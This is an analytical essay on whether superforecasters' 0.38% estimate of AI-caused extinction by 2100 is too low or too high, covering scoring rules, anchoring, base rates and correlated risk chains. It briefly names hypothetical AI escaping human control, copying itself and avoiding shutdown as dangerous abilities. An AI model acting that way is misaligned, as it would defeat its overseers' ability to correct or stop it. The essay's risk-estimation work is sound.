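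In the XPT, superforecasters answering in percentages gave 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 and 0.004% for extinction from natural causes by 2100. They were willing to use very small numbers in that format, so their higher figure for AI extinction by 2100 probably did not come only from a habit of thinking in whole percentages. But the earlier estimates in the tournament's background material, several of which were 5%, may still have influenced them.

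Examples can also raise an estimate. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. A single case is weak evidence, but researchers can use risks with known frequencies, like this one, to test ways of asking about rare events.

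Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute propose such tests. They would ask forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, and check whether their answers contradict each other. They also want to use simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities.

### Estimates since 2022

Participants stopped updating their XPT forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the 0.38% predates ChatGPT and most of the recent progress in AI.

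A reader of the Institute's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both did very well in a 2023 forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of catastrophe or extinction from AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he was worried about AI. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable, partly because nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant events.

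Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance, but a technology can be as important as electricity without threatening extinction. Their answers to the survey after the XPT are a better guide to how much their estimates of extinction should rise because of faster progress alone. If the superforecasters who responded became certain that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070, but otherwise kept their 2022 views, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise to about 1%.

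## Whether those low estimates are more likely too low or too high

Superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, and nobody can check that estimate against an outcome before then. People who think it is wrong therefore point to how the forecasters arrived at it and to mistakes forecasters have made elsewhere. Some of these arguments indicate whether the estimate is more likely too low or too high, while others indicate only that it could be far off.

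### The argument that the estimates are inflated

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a reliable model. Asteroid researchers combine the two, using a model to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and no tested model for estimating its probability. A forecaster's record on other questions could still be a reason to trust her, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to an event so different.

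This objection doesn't show which way the estimates err, since a baseless number can be too low as easily as too high. But they also give reasons to think the estimates are too high, starting with who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people worried about existential risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting. In the XPT, this applies more to the experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism, than to the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting geopolitical questions, where worrying about AI was no advantage. Selection is therefore a good reason to discount the experts' 3% but a weak reason to lower the superforecasters' 0.38%.

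Selection may also have worked the other way inside the tournament. A participant's account, *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, notes that 88 superforecasters, 27 AI specialists and 44 other experts answered the question on extinction caused by AI. The participant suspects that this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the specialists' view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's next argument is that a forecaster's record would not reveal inflated estimates of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage per question is about

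- ε²/4 = 0.000025 under the logarithmic score
- ε³/3 = 0.0000003 under the Brier score

Luck affects scores far more than a difference this small does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias.

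The comparison takes so many forecasts partly because F and G forecast different events, so each one's score depends heavily on which events she gets. If they forecast the same events, that source of luck disappears, because their scores are identical wherever they agree. The comparison then takes on the order of 100,000 forecasts under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%.

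Very large errors would show up sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. The same number of questions would usually expose the opposite error. If the true chance is 1% and she says one in a million, there is a 95% chance that at least one event happens. Researchers could therefore detect inflated forecasts of small risks, but only on questions they can settle, so it would still be unclear whether forecasters' skill carries over to AI.

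Scoring rules might also lead forecasters to give higher estimates. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a near-zero forecast of an event that happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor say an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. Their footnote specifies that her best answer is the mean of the probabilities she considers possible. The mean can be well above the median, but it is also the correct probability, so reporting it is not a bias. In any case, the XPT did not pay superforecasters for their own estimates of risk by 2100.

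Forecasters may anchor on earlier published estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results on AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists seven other estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI. They range from 0.0005% to 10%, and six of the seven are above 1%, so anchoring on them would probably have raised the superforecasters' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the next tournament, where forecasters paid to predict each other's answers could start from the XPT's medians. That would keep estimates near 0.38% whether the true risk was higher or lower. Anchoring is therefore evidence that later estimates are too low or too high only if we already know that the first number was wrong.

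### Too much humility about small numbers

Modesty can also inflate estimates, as titotal illustrates in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. He imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to rule anything out, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

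The XPT partly tests whether superforecasters treat a few per cent as the smallest respectable answer. They evidently didn't for extinction from natural causes by 2100. Their median was 0.0043%, while Toby Ord had estimated 0.01% over a slightly longer period. The test is weak because many participants had read Ord, and for AI they had no comparable estimate based on physical data to copy.

Individual participants were easier to sway. The participant who wrote the account first put the chance of natural extinction at 0.01%. Then someone mentioned alien invasion, which the organisers confirmed would count. He began to worry that an alien police force within about ten light years might get nervous about humans colonising other systems, and raised his estimate to 2%, a 200-fold increase. One such jump barely changes the median, but the median would rise if a vivid scenario affected most of the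 group.

The XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates. In the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI specialists, according to Hadshar. But these groups had only 16 and five members, and success at the task may partly reflect knowing the other forecasters, so the lower figures are only weak evidence that 0.38% is too high.

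### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, but set them aside mainly because people use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom, and they think whoever wants restrictions should carry the burden of proof. That principle may be sound for governments, but it doesn't help determine whether 0.38% is too low or too high. Nor can they show that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk by examining only the reasons they might do so.

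One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty is a reason to doubt low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about an event without precedent when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Defenders of such forecasts argue that everyone who uses words such as "negligible" has some range of probabilities in mind, and that stating the numbers lets other people check whether they are consistent.

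For example, someone might put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million, but say she would raise it to one in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the power grid, which she considers 1% likely. To be consistent, her current estimate must be at least 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the estimate she gave. We can detect this inconsistency without waiting until 2100.

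Another reader raised a problem with using any such figure in policy, since it may already assume that people will act to prevent the disaster. An asteroid is less likely to destroy civilisation if people would deflect it, so a low forecast that counts on deflection is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Many superforecasters gave low estimates for AI partly because they expected governments to regulate dangerous systems. If a government cites 0.38% as a reason not to regulate, one of the assumptions behind that figure no longer holds.

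### The argument that the estimates are too low

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller debate study started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Past stability is good evidence when the causes of change stay similar. But centuries without an AI catastrophe are almost no evidence about AI, because no machine then could have caused one. Forecasters who relied on the historical rate for the Millennium Prize problems made a similar mistake.

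According to the participant's account, many superforecasters in the XPT suspected that the progress of 2022 was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. For 75 years, advanced AI had seemed about 30 years away. The participant disagreed with them but found it hard to get them to look closely enough to see why. His main success was with someone who had thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, until the participant showed him existing work on the subject.

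He guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's effects this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. Superforecasters have since turned out to be too cautious about that. This weakens one of the supports for their estimate of 0.38% and is a reason to think the estimate is too low, though it doesn't show by how much.

The argument from short questions is weaker. Tournament forecasters can round small risks down to zero with almost no effect on their scores, and they might do the same on questions about 2100. But the superforecasters' medians imply an annual risk of AI extinction about 600 times higher after 2050 than before 2030, so they did not just extend a short-term estimate over a longer period. Their tournament record doesn't show whether the 0.38% estimate is accurate or too low.

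### Powerful AI, and extinction if it arrives

To see how much underestimated progress matters, it helps to split the estimate into two factors:

chance of AI extinction by 2100 = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance of extinction by 2100 if it arrives

If a forecaster gives powerful AI a 50% chance and assumes that weaker AI could not cause extinction, then an extinction estimate of 0.38% implies a conditional risk of 0.38/0.5 = 0.76%. If she raises the 50% to 95% after seeing rapid progress but leaves the conditional risk unchanged, her estimate rises only to 0.95 × 0.76% = 0.72%. With the same conditional risk, even certainty that powerful AI is coming would only double her original estimate.

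The XPT's superforecasters had less room than that. Hadshar reports that they gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The next table applies the same division to their estimate and others. The last two rows use the debate study's final figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and concern existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

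| Group | Powerful AI by 2100 | AI extinction or catastrophe by 2100 | Implied risk if powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 74.8% | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| XPT AI experts | 87% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Sceptics in the debate study | 90% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Concerned participants | 88% | 20% | 23% |

If the superforecasters became 95% sure that powerful AI would arrive and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise from 0.38% to 0.48%. With the AI experts' 87%, it would rise to 0.44%. If they instead kept their own forecast of powerful AI but adopted the experts' estimate of the risk if it arrives, their overall estimate would rise to 2.6%. In the debate study, the two sides were almost equally sure that powerful AI would arrive, but their estimates of the risk if it did differed by a factor of about 170.

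These divisions are rough because each combines medians that may come from different people, and only five AI specialists answered the question about Bostrom. The result also depends on the milestone. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Those who answered gave a median of 0.225% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Assuming all of that risk depends on AI reaching this stricter milestone by 2070, their estimate would rise to 0.225/0.13 = 1.7% if they were certain AI would reach it by then.

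When asked directly in the survey, superforecasters gave a median answer of 1%. But that question covered extinction from any cause, and their median for that in the main tournament was already 1%. The experts' figure was also the same on both questions, at 6%. The apparent increase could therefore come entirely from the change of wording, so it is poor evidence that superforecasters think early AGI would make extinction more likely.

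### Does faster progress raise the second factor?

Faster progress could make powerful AI more dangerous as well as more likely. The worried XPT teams argued that safety research was falling behind AI development, and that people might get only a few chances to correct a system's goals if its abilities grew suddenly. Governments would also have less time to write and enforce rules.

A forecaster who takes this seriously might have two cases in mind. If powerful AI develops gradually, which she considers 80% likely, she puts the risk at 0.2%. If it develops fast, she puts it at 1.75%. Her conditional risk is then

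0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1.75% = 0.51%

which is the superforecasters' figure. Now suppose that recent progress persuades her that fast development is 60% likely. Her conditional risk rises to 1.13%, and if she is also 95% sure that powerful AI will arrive, her estimate of extinction rises from 0.38% to about 1.1%. Most of the increase comes from the second factor.

Earlier arrival of advanced AI also leaves more time for something to go wrong before 2100. Superforecasters' median arrival date was 2060 in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, it was 2047, assuming advanced AI arrives this century. The two questions define the technology differently, but if the dates are roughly comparable, the period of exposure has grown from 40 years to 53. If the annual risk after arrival is constant, the longer exposure and a rise in the chance of arrival from 74.8% to 80% would together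 raise the 0.38% estimate to about 0.54%.

Some of the superforecasters' arguments do not depend on how fast AI advances. An AI that appears in 2040 would have as little reason to hunt down people in the Sahara as one that appears in 2080. AI systems might also help with safety research, as the less worried teams expected. In the debate study, the concerned participants said they would worry less if AI progressed for several more years without showing certain dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, so even fast progress would be mildly reassuring if those abilities did not appear.

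The sceptics in that study might have the most reason to raise their estimate. They gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, but their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned participants. The sceptics' low estimate for this century therefore depends on a very long gap between AI outperforming people at most cognitive work and AI determining what happens in the world. If the gap were 30 years, some of the danger they expect in later centuries would fall before 2100. Test scores alone can't show how long the gap will be. Companies' growing use of AI is more relevant, and forecasters have underestimated that too, though using AI at work is still far from handing over control.

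Underestimated progress thus suggests that both factors should be higher. Correcting the first would raise the superforecasters' estimate by at most about a third, if Bostrom's judgment is the right milestone. Correcting the second could raise it much more, but no one has measured by how much. Participants' short-term accuracy doesn't help estimate the size of that correction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found it unrelated to their views on risk.

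### Central guesses and averages

Another argument for a higher figure is that the true risk can be at most 0.38 percentage points below the 0.38% estimate, but could be tens of points above it. On this view, anyone who is unsure of the estimate should expect it to be too low.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 10%. She should report the average:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

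If she reports the figure she considers most likely, 0.1%, her answer is too low by a factor of 11. If she reports the average, 1.09%, she has already allowed for the possibility of a high risk, and raising her answer again would count that possibility twice. So the asymmetry shows a downward error only if forecasters report their most likely figure instead of the average.

The example also shows why "more likely too high" and "too low on average" are different claims. She thinks there is a 90% chance that 1.09% is too high, because the lower figure is probably right, and a 10% chance that it is too low by almost nine points. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel exactly, so 1.09% is the right estimate to report.

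We don't know which kind of figure the superforecasters gave. A scoring rule would have rewarded the average, but no such rule applied to their own forecasts for 2100. People who had worked through a detailed argument for safety may also have reported its result without allowing for the chance that it was mistaken. Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about 0.1%. This is a strong objection to estimates of one in a million, but a weaker one to 0.38%, which already allows for that much doubt.

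The same issue arises when researchers combine forecasts. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.09%. The median is safer if the tenth person was careless, but it discards useful information if she understood something the others missed.

Suppose a reader gives the superforecasters' 0.38% a weight of 80% and the AI experts' 3% a weight of 20%. Her estimate is 0.9%, more than double the superforecasters' figure. If she instead gives the 20% to someone who says one in a million, her estimate is 0.3%, only a fifth below the superforecasters' figure. For anyone who thinks the experts might be right, 0.38% is therefore too low as an overall estimate. How far it should rise depends on how much weight the experts deserve. Worried people are more likely to become AI experts, which is a reason to keep that weight modest.

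### What to compare AI with

A forecaster could try to replace these judgments with a base rate. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects comparisons for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. The table shows some of his figures for a 50-year period. The averages give more weight to the comparisons he finds more plausible.

| Compared with | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
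|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Serious incidents with existing AI | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

These figures apply once superhuman AI exists, so the fair comparison is with the superforecasters' conditional risk of 0.51%, which is far above the first two averages and far below the other three.

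How a comparison is set up matters as much as which comparison is chosen. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven caused no extinctions. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The extinctions also took tens of thousands of years, so to get a figure for 50 years, he has to assume that an AI would act much faster than humans did.

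No earlier invention caused extinction. He estimates the chance that the next one will with a standard rule, which gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. Seven inventions give about 6%, and 81 give 0.6%. The 0.5 comes from a starting assumption, not from history, so someone who began with a tenth as much weight on extinction would get answers ten times lower from the same record.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such comparisons because none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff presents them only as a starting point, but argues that they at least show what a person must believe to reach a high or low figure. For example, the species comparison implies a 6.7% risk. Someone who gave it a 1-in-13 chance of being the right guide would estimate about 0.5% (6.7%/13), even if every other comparison implied no risk. A forecaster with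 a much lower conditional risk must be very confident that the comparison is misleading, or must prefer the version that averages over all primates.

One reason for such confidence is that humans design AI systems, whereas mammoths had no control over human evolution. Another is that much of the damage humans did to other species came from hunting and disease. Freitas-Groff leans slightly the other way, because an AI might be able to improve itself. His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the comparisons. This range supports the claim that 0.38% could be wrong by a large factor, but it doesn't show whether 0.38% is too low or too high.

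More data would not necessarily narrow the uncertainty. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks that found a regular pattern in the number of deaths. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. But this extends the pattern seven powers of ten beyond the data, and the pattern's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of more than ten billion.

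### What carries over from other forecasts

Most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns events far more common than extinction. The next table shows what we can infer from each kind of evidence about whether 0.38% is too low or too high.

| Evidence | Error found | Bearing on 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Political experts | Too much probability on change | A reason to distrust vivid scenarios. No reason to cut a forecast already near zero, since outcomes the experts dismissed happened too often |
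| 25-year forecasts | Too high for proliferation, too low for borders | No single direction |
| Good Judgment Project tournament | Noise raised average forecasts of uncommon change | Could inflate a mean, but hardly a median |
| Laboratory choices | Too little weight on rare events after small samples | Concerns choices more than stated probabilities |
| Covid-19 | Slow reaction to rapid growth | Upwards, if the danger grows with AI's abilities |
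| AI test results | Too little progress expected | Upwards |
| Percentages or odds | The public's median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million | Shows that wording can matter enormously, but not which wording is right |

It is unclear whether extinction resembles proliferation, which requires several conditions, or border change, which can happen in many ways, and this makes the contrast between them less useful. The sceptics think extinction requires a long chain of events in which AI becomes powerful, acquires harmful goals, escapes control and then reaches almost everyone on Earth. But the concerned group's first point was that *survival* requires many things to go right, according to a reader who compared the two sides' summaries in the debate study.

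The two descriptions can lead to very different numbers even when the inputs to both sound moderate. If extinction requires five independent steps with a 20% chance each, its probability is 0.03%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is 41%.

Neither calculation is reliable, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal points out that a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage would still be 50%, but his chance of winning the nomination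 would be about 27%.

Correlation would raise a sceptic's estimate, because an AI that could escape human control would probably also be better at overcoming later obstacles. It would lower a worried forecaster's estimate, because a society that gets one safeguard right is more likely to get the others right. In the examples above, it would raise the 0.03% estimate and lower the 41% estimate.
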